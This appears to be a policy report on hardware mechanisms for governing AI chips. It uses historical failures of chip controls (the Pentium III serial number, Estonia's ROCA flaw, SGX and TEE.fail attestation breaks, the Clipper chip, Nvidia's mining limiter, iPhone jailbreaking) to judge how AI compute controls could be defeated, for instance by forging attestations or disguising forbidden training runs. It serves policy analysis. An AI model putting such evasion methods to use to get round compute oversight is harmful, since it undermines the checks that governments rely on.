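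Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against attackers who infer secrets from a circuit's power use or disrupt it with sudden voltage changes. Designers of payment cards have found that such defences take up a lot of space. Even if they tripled the size of every block, though, the blocks would fill only 1.5% of the chip, so space alone is unlikely to rule the idea out. The extra power and design work could matter more. The blocks also do a simpler job than flexHEG, since each measures the use of its own chip and keeps no log that would connect thousands of chips to one training run.

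The remaining design would reuse an H100's existing performance counters and add a maximum set by a licence. The counters are cheap but weak against a hostile owner, so Ansari suggests using them first for domestic regulation, where cloud companies are cooperative, and using enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

Ansari also says that nobody has addressed how much performance would drop if all of a chip's traffic passed through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne's encryption figures cover part of that drop, but they are calculations on paper and don't include the work of checking the rules.

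### What is ready, according to Ansari

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms using a simplified version of technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that engineers use to describe progress from a basic idea to a proven product. These are the ratings most relevant to chips:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Levels 7–9: a functional prototype or product exists | Physical inspections, power monitoring |
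| Near-term | Levels 4–6: needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation and licensing built on commercial security features |
| Requires research and development | Levels 2–3: plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, flexHEG claims, off-switches, hardware-enforced licences, attestation that resists hostile states |
| Speculative | Level 1: a concept with no clear way to build it | Joint approval of training runs by several parties, networking limits built into chips |

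The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are largely in the bottom two rows. In 2024, the memo also rated flexHEG's components below its readiness goal, placing them between levels 2 and 6 when the goal was at least level 7.

The lowest rating goes to the option of making large training runs depend on the consent of several governments, which sets flexHEG apart politically. The signature check itself is easy, and Petrie and Aarne write one in a few dozen lines of code. More work on chips won't settle Ansari's doubts, which are about who would hold the keys, how the participants would choose the signatories, and what would happen if a signatory failed to answer.

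Ansari rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented state and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. This method is sensible, but the ratings can be out of date. Ansari rated software location checks only "near-term" in April 2026, although Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence the previous December. The ratings also measure whether someone has built a mechanism, not whether it would survive an attack by a government.

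### If a treaty depends on the chips

A flaw in Fleet Intelligence might let smugglers hide some chips. Under a treaty, governments would limit their own AI programmes because they trusted the chips' reports on other countries' programmes. If they learned of a serious flaw, each would have to wonder whether a rival had found it first and was already ahead.

A simple model in the flexHEG reports shows why a hidden flaw could make an agreement collapse. In the model, states keep to the agreement if cheating would give them no more than a 75% chance of winning the AI race, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. For a rough calculation, suppose the existing balance is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Cheating is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.9, or about 1.01, which is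 barely better than the existing balance. But if a hidden flaw let a state cheat undetected for longer and raised its chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2.

The damage also depends on how many devices an attacker has to compromise. A forbidden training run would need a large number, but stealing a powerful model from protected hardware might take only one. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices at random. The chance of picking at least one sabotaged device would be 63% if the manufacturer had sabotaged 1,000, over 99% for 5,000, and 1% for ten. Sampling would not help much with an accidental design error, because every faulty device would match its approved design.

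The states could fix faulty firmware with an update, but a quorum would have to sign it. A state exploiting the flaw could refuse to sign, and with enough allies it could block the update. If the fault was in the enclosure, the states would have to replace or refit the hardware and inspect more often in the meantime.

They would also want to know who had already used the flaw. Petrie and Aarne note that inspectors could run improved checks on old usage logs, so a cheat could still be discovered later. In the original vision, chips enforced the rules and reported nothing to any authority, which would have left investigators with much less evidence. The 2025 version would probably recover from a flaw better because it gave up some of that privacy.

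*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that years of commercial use would expose major flaws in the chips before any treaty relied on them. It also argues that once a treaty was in force, physical inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and espionage would make it hard for a leading developer to exploit any remaining flaws. Intelligence agencies have played a similar role in nuclear arms control by helping the International Atomic Energy Agency identify undeclared sites.

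Early use would expose accidental faults and many security holes. It is less likely to expose the flaws that matter most to a treaty, because an intelligence agency that found one would have good reason to keep it secret until its rivals depended on the system. Aarne and Petrie propose rewarding people who report flaws and inviting intelligence agencies to attack the production process, but an agency might hold back its best method if it could give its country a lead in AI.

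The other safeguards also work better against some kinds of cheating than others. Satellites can help find an undeclared data centre, and an inspector can find a broken seal. But if a flaw let a declared data centre disguise a forbidden training run as serving customers, the building, the chips and the seals would all look normal. Detecting the run would probably take a whistleblower, a spy or someone with access to the developer's code, and flexHEG was supposed to make that access unnecessary.

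## What happened when identity and attestation features failed

Companies and governments have used chip identities and attestation for more than 25 years, and three of these features ran into serious trouble: a serial number in Intel's Pentium III, the keys in Estonia's identity cards, and the trusted execution environments that cloud companies offer. Nobody has yet relied on a guarantee processor, which would do more than these features, so there is no record of how governments would react to a flaw in one.

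### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III, its new processor for personal computers, would contain a unique number that software could read. Companies could use the number to track their machines, and websites could use it alongside a password to check who was logging in. Intel called the number a "first step" in a briefing for computer makers, reproduced in The Register's *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000). Intel planned to establish the machine's identity in 1999 and add further security features in 2000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel*.

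On 25 January, privacy groups called for a boycott of all Intel products, with a parody of the company's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Intel had originally planned to let users turn the number off, but it would have come back on whenever the computer restarted. The company quickly gave way and supplied a program that kept the number off unless the user chose otherwise.

That did not satisfy the critics. In a letter of 28 January, reproduced in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), four organisations told Intel's chief executive that the number was a threat "whether the default is on or off". They expected websites to start requiring it, and a switch is little use to someone whose bank requires the number.

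The switch was also weaker than it sounded. Once software had disabled the number, only resetting the processor could re-enable it, but some computers did this when they woke from sleep. Intel's program therefore checked every 15 seconds and turned the number off again if necessary. Intel admitted that a skilled attacker could tamper with any software, including this program.

The number offered little security in return. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared it to a national identity card, which works only if the inspector can tell whether it is forged. The Pentium III had no secret key and signed nothing, so a website could not verify the number sent by software on the user's computer. A signed device identity solves this problem but doesn't address the privacy groups' objection and, if anything, makes tracking people more reliable because nobody can fake it.

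Intel dropped the processor serial number from its next processor in the spring of 2000. *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) quoted an unnamed source at the company as saying the gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". Publicly, Intel denied that privacy groups had forced the decision. A spokesman said security companies had not adopted the number, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), and Microsoft said it had never used it and knew of no software company that had.

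Both explanations are probably true, because a feature that hardly anyone uses isn't worth much bad publicity. The protest was fairly small. Intel counted a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, compared with thousands a day in 1994 over a flaw in the original Pentium. But few people would have complained about losing the serial number.

This case complicates the view that a small feature is a safe place to start. The number could not stop a computer from doing anything, and no breach forced Intel to withdraw it, yet its failure also harmed the features that were supposed to follow. McCullagh reported that Intel also left out hardware support for digital certificates, which banks had wanted and which would have been much more useful for security.

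### The serial number comes back

Intel directed customers to the work of an industry group, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. That work led to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip now standard in PCs. A TPM holds secret keys and can attest to the software a computer has loaded, so it does far more than the serial number did. People objected to it, but computer makers kept installing it.

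Intel also brought back the serial number, this time for servers. Its Xeon processors have a Protected Processor Inventory Number, which is set in the factory. According to Phoronix's *Convenient Intel PPIN Reporting To Come With Linux 5.18*, the number can be traced to a particular factory and production run. Operators of large data centres use it to find faulty processors and keep inventories. AMD has an equivalent.

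In January 2022 Tony Luck, an Intel engineer, proposed making a processor's unique serial number easier to read in Linux. He argued that the privacy risk was small because Intel enabled the number only on server chips. Petkov, a Linux maintainer, rejected that argument in his reply, *x86/sysfs* (Petkov, 2022), because Intel could easily change its policy. He accepted a different argument, that only the machine's administrator could read the number and could already get it by other means. Linux adopted the change. Luck kept the restriction to administrators, explaining in his final description, *topology/sysfs* (Luck, 2022), that it was there "in case there are still people concerned" about a unique serial number.

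So people accepted much the same feature once it served the machine's owner and ordinary programs could not see it. AI chips are also server chips, and their owners have the same practical reasons to want an inventory number. But an export official wants to read the number for a different purpose, and Petkov's doubt about relying on a maker's current policy applies to that use too.

### A flaw in more than half of Estonia's identity cards

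The German company Infineon made many of the TPMs in PCs, as well as the chips in Estonia's identity cards. In 2017 researchers found that many Infineon chips had been generating weak keys, so that an attacker with enough computing power could work out a private key from the matching public key. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected at least a billion chips worldwide, including TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

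A similar flaw in an AI chip would be worse than an owner extracting one key in a laboratory, because someone could impersonate a chip without ever having touched it. They would need only its public key, which everyone who verifies the chip must have.

Estonia depended on its identity cards more than almost any other country did. Citizens living there must have one from the age of 15, and they use it to sign contracts, file taxes, see medical records and vote. Nearly 5,000 public and private services accepted the card, and many had no acceptable paper alternative. The flaw affected cards issued since October 2014, about 750,000 to 800,000 of them in a country of 1.3 million people.

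The official warning channels failed. Austria had cancelled the certificates of an affected provider in June 2017 and informed Estonia, but the Estonian authority initially decided the tip did not concern its cards, according to Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*. Gemalto, which made the cards, later claimed it had also warned Estonia in June, and officials replied that the information had been too vague to act on. Estonian officials took the problem seriously only when the researchers wrote to them on 30 August.

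The government then told the public, although local elections with online voting were only weeks away. Valtna-Dvořák (2020), in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*, analysed interviews with 41 experts close to the response. They recalled that the prime minister, whose party was known for opposing online voting, promised to repair the cards and backed the digital identity system. They also said that Estonia had not told users about a similar crisis in 2011, and several thought openness had worked better.

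Officials were still too optimistic at first. When the researchers published a summary in October, the police said it gave them no reason to suspend any certificates. Others then found a faster version of the attack, in some cases more than ten times as fast, according to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards.

### Repairing the cards without replacing them

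The flaw affected keys for RSA, one type of cryptography. Estonia was able to repair the cards because their firmware also contained unused software for another type, based on elliptic curves. An update allowed the card to generate a new key of the second type and receive a new certificate. Citizens could do this at home with a card reader or go to a police office. The authority concluded that the country would have suffered much more without the spare software.

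Estonia could update its cards instead of replacing them, which was unusual. The Internet Society's *ROCA* advised that replacing the device might be the most practical fix for smart cards in general. Estonia had also arranged to suspend certificates, whereas other countries had to revoke theirs. A suspended card stopped working online until its owner updated it, but it did not have to be replaced.

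Technical problems appeared as soon as the main round of updates began on 31 October. Police offices stayed open longer, and temporary ones opened in shopping centres at weekends. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reported that people had updated 327,000 cards by 8 December. By the end of March the total had reached 494,000, or 95% of the cards that people had used electronically in the past year. On 1 April 2018 the government permanently revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 other cards, most of which had not been used online for a year. The Authority wrote in *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) that it knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

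The backup system, Mobile-ID, was a disappointment. It keeps its keys in a phone's SIM card and did not have the flaw, so existing users could carry on as normal. But new users needed an identity card with valid certificates to activate it online, which Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees recognised as a single point of failure. Mobile-ID gained 26,000 users during the crisis, bringing its total to only 160,000.

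An AI chip registry could have the same weakness. If officials enrolled chips by their signed identities, used those identities to confirm the chips' locations, and used the results to decide which sites to inspect, one bad batch of keys would undermine all three steps. At least some of the records would have to come from sources that don't depend on the keys, such as delivery documents or an inspector who had opened the server.

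### Did Estonians stop trusting the cards?

The best early evidence comes from the elections of October 2017, before the repair was available. Cybernetica's *Record amount of i-votes given via updated internet voting software* reports that people cast 186,034 votes online, 31.7% of the total, up from 21.2% in the previous local elections in 2013. Cybernetica made the voting software, so it had an interest in presenting this as a success, but the increase is still large. Many voters used cards they had been told were flawed.

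The increase has lasted. In the local elections of October 2025, voters cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, or about 46%, according to *Local elections 2025* (2025) on the election office's website, Valimised.ee.

Neither figure measures trust directly, since people also vote online for convenience. One of Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees thought convenience outweighed worries about trust, and another thought people had lost some confidence in technology in general but not in the card or the state. These interviewees had helped manage the crisis, and the authority in charge had commissioned the original study, so they were likely to see the outcome favourably. Still, online voting probably wouldn't have kept growing for eight years if the flaw had badly damaged trust.

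Estonia also changed the system, and citizens can now prove their identity online with the card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, an app that the banks launched. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* (2025), the three have the same functions and are interchangeable in most services. A flaw in one would therefore be much less disruptive than the card's flaw was in 2017.

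The state had decided not to hold data on which citizens used their cards most, so officials had to ask the private company that issued the certificates. This slowed the response but may have helped to preserve trust. Several interviewees would have liked faster access but thought the state should not have it, because people would see it as a backdoor. A government that wanted its chip register to be trusted in the same way would have to give up some data its investigators would find useful.

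### Patching Intel's enclaves

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. SGX lets a program set up its own trusted execution environment, called an enclave. This appeals to people whose software runs on someone else's computer, or who want to prove something about their own. The messaging service Signal uses SGX to find which of a user's contacts have accounts without seeing the user's address book.

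In August 2018, researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a flaw that could expose an SGX machine's attestation keys and let an attacker forge its reports. Intel issued updates and then renewed the keys. An SGX processor derives its secrets partly from the version of its microcode, the lowest layer of its firmware, so a patched processor can obtain keys that an unpatched one cannot reproduce. Verifiers can then refuse reports signed with the old keys.

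Intel has had to do this repeatedly. In 2020, researchers reported another flaw that exposed attestation keys, this time on fully updated machines. Each renewal let verifiers once again tell repaired machines from ones whose reports might be false. A chip that reports its usage or location would also need a way to renew its keys, and its maker would have to design that in before selling the chip.

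Renewal does not undo earlier damage. In 2022 researchers showed that they could obtain a master key from Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions confidential, because the network still accepted machines with a known flaw. Changing the key protected new transactions, but anyone who had taken the old key could still read earlier ones. Similarly, if an AI chip's owner had forged a year of usage logs before a patch, the signatures on those logs would still look valid, and a regulator would need other evidence to decide which logs to believe.

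Intel dropped SGX from new desktop and laptop processors, starting with the generation released in 2021. PCs with those processors could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, whose copy protection required SGX. But Intel kept SGX in its server processors, where more customers had a use for it. It also introduced a successor, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine instead of one program. Cloud companies adopted TDX, which still relies on SGX to sign its attestation reports.

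### Attacks the makers never promised to stop

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, showed that an attacker with physical access to a current server could extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. The attacker could also forge Intel's attestations and use them to undermine the protection of Nvidia GPUs in the same system. A few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap had reported related weaknesses in servers with an older type of memory.

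Intel and AMD replied that they did not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's threat model has a similar exclusion. In the same month, AMD issued firmware updates for a separate flaw that a cloud operator could exploit through software. AMD's response therefore depended more on the kind of access an attacker needed than on the harm to the customer.

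The exclusion is reasonable for the makers' usual customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company can assume that the company guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if its staff were caught tampering with machines. An update also could not easily have solved the problem, because the weakness was in how the hardware encrypts memory.

An export official can't assume any of this about a chip's owner, yet Fleet Intelligence relies on the same kind of attestation for Nvidia's newer GPUs. If an owner secretly extracted a key, the maker could revoke it only after learning of the theft, and a careful owner would hide the theft by continuing to give ordinary answers with the stolen key.

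Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. In 2022, four years after Foreshadow, Signal rebuilt its contact service and kept SGX. Cloud companies still sell confidential computing, and Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available seven months after TEE.fail.

This is weaker evidence of trust than it looks. An imperfect enclave is usually better than none for a cloud customer, because it still keeps out a curious employee or someone who has broken in over the network. Customers can also add other protections. Signal worked with outside researchers on a design for its data recovery system that divides secrets among hardware from different makers, so that breaking one maker's product is not enough to expose them. A regulator relying on a single GPU maker would have no second maker's key to compare, and a partly reliable report may be of very little use to it if smugglers exploit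 the unreliable part.

### What an AI chip's owner would lose

Estonia and Intel's server customers kept features with serious flaws, while Intel gave up the Pentium III serial number, which had not failed technically. Whether users benefited from the feature mattered more than how serious its flaws were, as with Apple's Secure Enclave. Without the features, Estonians would have lost their online services and cloud customers would have lost extra protection, but Pentium III owners lost almost nothing.

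An identity feature that exists only for export control would put AI chip owners in the same position as Pentium III owners, since most of the benefit would go to a foreign government. Buyers who need Nvidia's chips might put up with it, but they would have no reason to defend it after a scandal. Intel also called its serial number a first step without explaining what would come next. It would be safer to use keys that owners already want for protecting their models or managing their inventory, and to say from the start who else will check them.

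Whether a repair works also depends on the owner's interests. Estonians with flawed cards had reason to update them, because the flaw could harm them and they could not use online services until they did. A smuggler would want a chip's flaw left unpatched, as Rohlf warned about firmware licences, and the chip would still work after a regulator stopped trusting its reports.

Estonia's result would therefore be much worse if repeated with AI chips. Owners renewed 95% of the cards in active use, and the other 5% mainly put their own holders at risk. If owners updated 95% of a million exported chips, the remaining 50,000 could still give false reports, and many of those would probably belong to the owners with the most to hide.

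## What happened when controls built into chips failed

Intel's serial number and Estonia's cards could only identify a machine or a person, but the chips in three other products could restrict what people did. The Clipper chip of 1993 would not decrypt a telephone call unless the other phone had sent the data that American police would need to listen in. Nvidia's graphics cards of 2021 slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, and iPhones block software that Apple has not approved. People found ways round all three controls, and only Apple's is still in use.

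### A telephone with a spare key for the police

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls made on an ordinary telephone. American officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and designs American ones, hurriedly drew up an alternative. According to Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the government persuaded AT&T to use the NSA's chip instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices. Officials called the chip Clipper and the system key escrow. It worked like this:

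1. The factory gave each chip a serial number and a permanent secret key. It split a copy of the key in two and sent one half to each of two government agencies.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that call only.
3. Each chip sent the other a block of data containing its serial number and a locked copy of the temporary key. Only the chip's permanent key could unlock the copy.
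4. The receiving chip checked the block and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed.
5. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number from the block, collect both halves of the permanent key from the agencies, and use it to recover the temporary key.

The refusal in step 4 enforced the scheme. Without it, callers could have used the NSA's strong cipher and left out the part meant for the police.

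The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) promised that the Clipper programme would be voluntary and would give the police no new powers. The cipher would stay secret, but the government would let outside experts examine it. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) made Clipper an optional standard for federal agencies and eased its export to most countries. It named the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the two agencies that would hold the keys, and said the administration did not intend to force anyone to use a particular technology.

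Since the government couldn't compel people to use Clipper, it hoped to make the chip popular by buying it in large numbers. Froomkin (1996) explains in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that anyone who wanted to make encrypted calls to officials would then have had a reason to buy the same equipment, and large orders might have lowered the price.

### The flaw of 1994

The NSA lent Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a device containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish whatever he found. In 1994 he reported that the check in step 4 was too weak. A user could find by trial and error a false block of data that the other phone would accept but the police could not use. The New York Times put the story on its front page.

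NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* of 2 June 1994 pointed out that nobody could use this flaw to listen to other people's calls. It also quoted Blaze's estimate that the method would delay the start of a call by 28 minutes. NIST argued that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would find it easier to use a different device or to encrypt the call a second time.

All of this was true, but the last point undermined the case for Clipper. If criminals could use something else, the chip would help the police only against those who chose a phone that the government had announced it could tap. Critics had been making this argument since 1993.

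NIST added that government researchers had already known that users could defeat the police's access and had accepted this as a trade-off. That may well have been a reasonable engineering decision, but the White House had not mentioned the weakness when it announced the chip. The public learned of it from a newspaper, so the government's explanation sounded like an excuse. Fixing the check would presumably have required new chips, and so few of the old ones were in use that there was little reason to make replacements.

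### How much did the flaw matter?

Few people outside the government wanted the Clipper chip. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 telephone devices in four models by early 1996. Two of the models had no Clipper chip, and government customers bought most of the units that had only Clipper.

Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the Clipper chip's end, but that the scheme would have failed anyway. The AT&T device cost over $1,000 when ordinary software was starting to encrypt data for almost nothing. The government would also have had to protect a growing database of keys that foreign spies would want to steal. Blaze has good reason to exaggerate the importance of his discovery, so his view that it wasn't decisive is fairly convincing.

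Distrust of the government mattered too. Froomkin notes that the agencies had written the rules for releasing keys without specific authority from Congress, so they could change them at any time, perhaps without telling the public. If an agency carelessly let a key leak, the phone's owner apparently could not sue it. Once the police had a phone's permanent key, they could decrypt every later call on it, because nobody could change the key.

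A related chip with the same kind of escrow did better. The American military adopted a card containing it for its messaging system, which was expected to have two million users. The government was both the customer and the holder of the keys, so it did not have to trust an outsider with them.

### Two successors that fared no better

On 20 July 1994, seven weeks after NIST's reply, Vice President Al Gore wrote to a congresswoman who opposed Clipper that the chip was a standard for telephones, not computer networks. The Los Angeles Times called this a retreat in *Effort to Control Computer Data Encoding Ended* (1994). In *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter* (1994), Senator Leahy saw "no change in policy", while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, declared Clipper "a dead end". The policy had indeed not changed, although the chip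 did prove to be a dead end.

Gore offered to work with industry on a cheaper system that could run in software and would not need a secret cipher. This answered complaints about cost and secrecy, which suggests that those complaints worried the administration more than Blaze's flaw did. The administration went on to propose two more versions of escrow:

| Version | Who would hold the keys | What it offered | What happened |
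|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper, 1993 | Two government agencies | A cipher with an 80-bit key, exportable to most countries from 1994 | Few private buyers |
| Software key escrow, 1995 | Approved private organisations | Export of products with keys of up to 64 bits, when the usual limit was 40 | Companies objected to the conditions |
| Key recovery, 1996 | Trusted private organisations | Temporary permission to export products with 56-bit keys | Companies joined, but the government gave up the policy |

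Both later versions moved the copies of users' keys from the government to other holders, but users would still have been buying a product designed to let officials read their messages. Software key escrow also came with burdensome conditions. Makers could not publish their source code, so outside experts could not check the product properly, and the product had to refuse to communicate with products that lacked escrow.

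Key recovery attracted more companies because it offered them an immediate benefit. From October 1996 they could apply to export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. The government would renew their licences every six months if they showed progress. Eleven companies formed an alliance to work on it, and more than forty others later joined. But in September 1997 Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA had helped found the alliance, wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's lives.

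The administration promoted key recovery until 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. By the end of the decade it had relaxed the export rules without getting escrow in return.

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, asked eleven people involved in the dispute why the policy ended. Most gave great weight to the software industry's argument that foreign customers would refuse products the American government could read. None named the flaw Blaze found as the decisive reason. Some of the eleven had lobbied for the industry and may have wanted credit for the outcome, but several former officials agreed with them, as did Dorothy Denning, one of Clipper's best-known defenders. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed and put more weight on court rulings and public anger about privacy.

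The interviews are better evidence about why the government abandoned escrow in general than about why so few people bought Clipper phones. The industry's argument may also have been weaker than it seemed. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought companies might have sold escrowed products in Turkey, for example, if Turkish authorities had held the keys.

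### What Clipper can teach chip policy

The argument about foreign customers is weaker for AI chips. In 1993 an industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones, and anyone could copy encryption software such as the free program PGP. A buyer who dislikes a control on Nvidia's chips has far fewer alternatives, and a programmer can't quickly make a substitute. A control could therefore last even if many buyers resented it, at least until other countries make competitive chips.

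The export bargain of 1996 is a closer parallel, because CNAS also proposes rewarding chipmakers with access to foreign markets. The government then allowed exports first in return for promises of future products, and Jarvis and Martin could not establish whether the companies ever meant to keep those promises. Commerce could avoid the same mistake by approving extra sales only after outsiders have tested a working feature.

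Nvidia draws a much broader lesson, that governments should not require controls in hardware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, presented the "Clipper Chip debacle" as proof of this in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He published it in English and Chinese in August 2025, soon after China's regulator had summoned the company. CPO Magazine thought the post addressed American lawmakers at least as much as China.

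The post is right that Clipper created a central target for attackers and that official access made people trust the product less. But the flaw Blaze found let users keep the police out of their own calls, and it did not make anyone else's calls less secure. That differs from the post's claim that the flaws researchers found could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software.

Clipper is also a stronger argument against some controls than others. A thief who stole the escrowed keys could have listened to private calls. A thief who stole the key to a remote kill switch could shut down other people's chips, so Nvidia's comparison fits kill switches well. But a thief who stole a regulator's key for signing offline licences could only give chips extra permission to run, which would ruin the export control but not expose the owners' data or stop their work. A location check doesn't require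 anyone else to hold a key to the chip.

### Nvidia's own limit on cryptocurrency mining

Four years before Reber's post, Nvidia sold graphics cards with a control that many buyers didn't want. In early 2021, people were buying cards designed for video games to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network paid people whose computers solved puzzles. That February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half. The company wanted to keep the cards available to gamers, and it sold separate processors to miners.

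This control restricted what owners could do with their hardware. It was not a backdoor, because Nvidia didn't hide it and nobody could operate it remotely. Nvidia said the limit would be hard to remove because the driver (the software that operates the card), the card's firmware and its silicon all checked one another.

Weeks later, Nvidia itself accidentally removed the mining limit on some RTX 3060 cards. A test driver it released in March 2021 contained internal development code that let them mine at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The checks between driver and card didn't block it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver. Nvidia then released new versions of its cards that needed newer drivers, which preserved the limit on cards sold later but not on those people already owned.

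In 2022, developers of mining software found ways to restore full speed. That September, Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

### Why recognising a workload is harder than counting cycles

The meter in Petrie's licensing firmware counts clock cycles, which every program uses, so disguising a program can't get around it. A workload limit depends on inferring what a program is doing from signs such as its memory use. It can mistakenly slow down a harmless program or let a forbidden one through, and making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common.

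False alarms would be especially disruptive in a data centre. Suppose each of 100,000 chips checks its workload once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm once in a million checks. The chips would run 144 million checks a day and raise 144 false alarms, or one every ten minutes on average. If the chips are all training one model together, slowing a single chip may hold up the rest. Chips could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but an owner could then try to run forbidden work in short bursts.

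Ethereum mining should also have been an easy workload to recognise. The network accepted only correct answers to one published calculation, so miners could rearrange their programs but not change the result. By contrast, AI developers can change a model's design, the precision of its arithmetic or the order of the work, and no outside network will reject the result. Even if nobody had defeated Nvidia's limit, its success would have been weak evidence that a chip could reliably recognise forbidden AI training.

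The failures did Nvidia little harm. Gamers might have found it harder to buy a card, but nobody's safety depended on the limit, and Nvidia got paid whether a gamer or a miner bought the card. Nvidia had set the limit itself, so it did not have to explain the failure to a regulator or another country. A government that had allowed exports because of a similar limit on AI training would have much more to lose, since the chips would already be abroad.

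### Why Apple's control has lasted

The iPhone, which CNAS cites as a working on-chip control, checks software in stages. When the phone starts, code fixed in its processor checks that the next piece of software carries Apple's signature. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system, which checks the apps.

People have been defeating these checks, a practice known as jailbreaking, since the first iPhone came out in 2007. Apple usually responds with an update, which most owners install because it also adds functions and fixes flaws that criminals could exploit. Apple's servers have to approve each installation of the operating system, and they stop approving old versions after a while, so an owner who has updated generally can't go back to a version with a known flaw.

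In 2019 a researcher published a flaw that no update could fix, because it was in the permanent startup code of several generations of iPhones. The flaw did not end Apple's control, partly because an attacker needed to have the phone in hand and partly because newer models lacked it. The problem shrank over the next few years as owners replaced their old phones for other reasons.

Apple can respond quickly because it designs the processor, writes the operating system and decides which apps to approve. Nvidia controls its chips, firmware and drivers, but other companies build many of the servers and run the data centres. A government would set the rule but depend on Nvidia to repair the mechanism. If the two disagreed about how urgent a flaw was, the repair could be delayed, leaving chips exposed.

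Apple can also tolerate some failures. If one owner in a hundred jailbreaks a phone, the other 99 are still protected. A single failure matters more for an export control, because the one owner who defeats it may be a smuggler it was meant to stop.

Owners accept the control largely because it protects them from malicious software, but it also helps Apple earn commissions from app developers. The European Union objected to Apple's market power, and in 2024 a new law made the company allow other app stores there. Apple kept its checks and changed what they would accept. So a government can change the rule a control enforces without removing the control, but the EU could threaten Apple with large fines, an advantage a foreign buyer of AI chips would lack.

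### When the owner is a government

A state trying to defeat a control on AI chips would behave differently from a miner or an iPhone owner. People who jailbreak iPhones often publish their methods, so Apple learns what to fix. An intelligence agency would keep its method secret, and it could study the chips in a laboratory for years.

Updates would be less effective too. An iPhone owner who refuses them eventually loses access to new apps. Nvidia has some of the same leverage, because AI developers want its newest software for better performance. But a government that only needed its chips to finish a particular training run could keep them offline with old software that worked.

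A rule made by a rival government is also harder to accept than one made by Apple. Clipper's later versions failed to persuade the European Commission, which rejected key escrow in October 1997 even though most of its members were American allies. Buyers now have another reason for suspicion. Jarvis and Martin describe NSA documents, leaked in 2013, about a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption products. They think the agency may have invested more in secret access after losing the public argument over escrow. That history would make it harder for the United States to convince buyers that a new chip control does only what is in its published design.

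Offline licensing might offer owners one benefit of the kind Apple provides. Petrie points out that stolen chips would soon stop working without new licences, which should deter thieves. That could appeal to a company that owns many expensive GPUs. But a Chinese company would probably worry more about US officials refusing to renew its licences than about theft.

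## Arguments for starting small and for building the full scheme first

Both camps expect the first mechanisms to have flaws, but they disagree about which flaws governments could recover from and how much time is left. People who would start small worry about relying too heavily on hardware that nobody has tested against a hostile owner. Those who would build the full scheme first worry that by the time the small features have been tested, it will be too late to add anything stronger to the chips.

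### What a small start has going for it

A government that promises little has less to explain when a mechanism fails. If officials say only that a location check helps them choose which data centres to inspect, a smuggler who fools it may embarrass them but won't stop the inspections. CNAS relies on this reasoning when it treats early firmware licensing as an extra precaution. A call for research proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, also suggests that mechanisms tailored to verify specific properties "might be technically easier and more desirable" than flexible ones.

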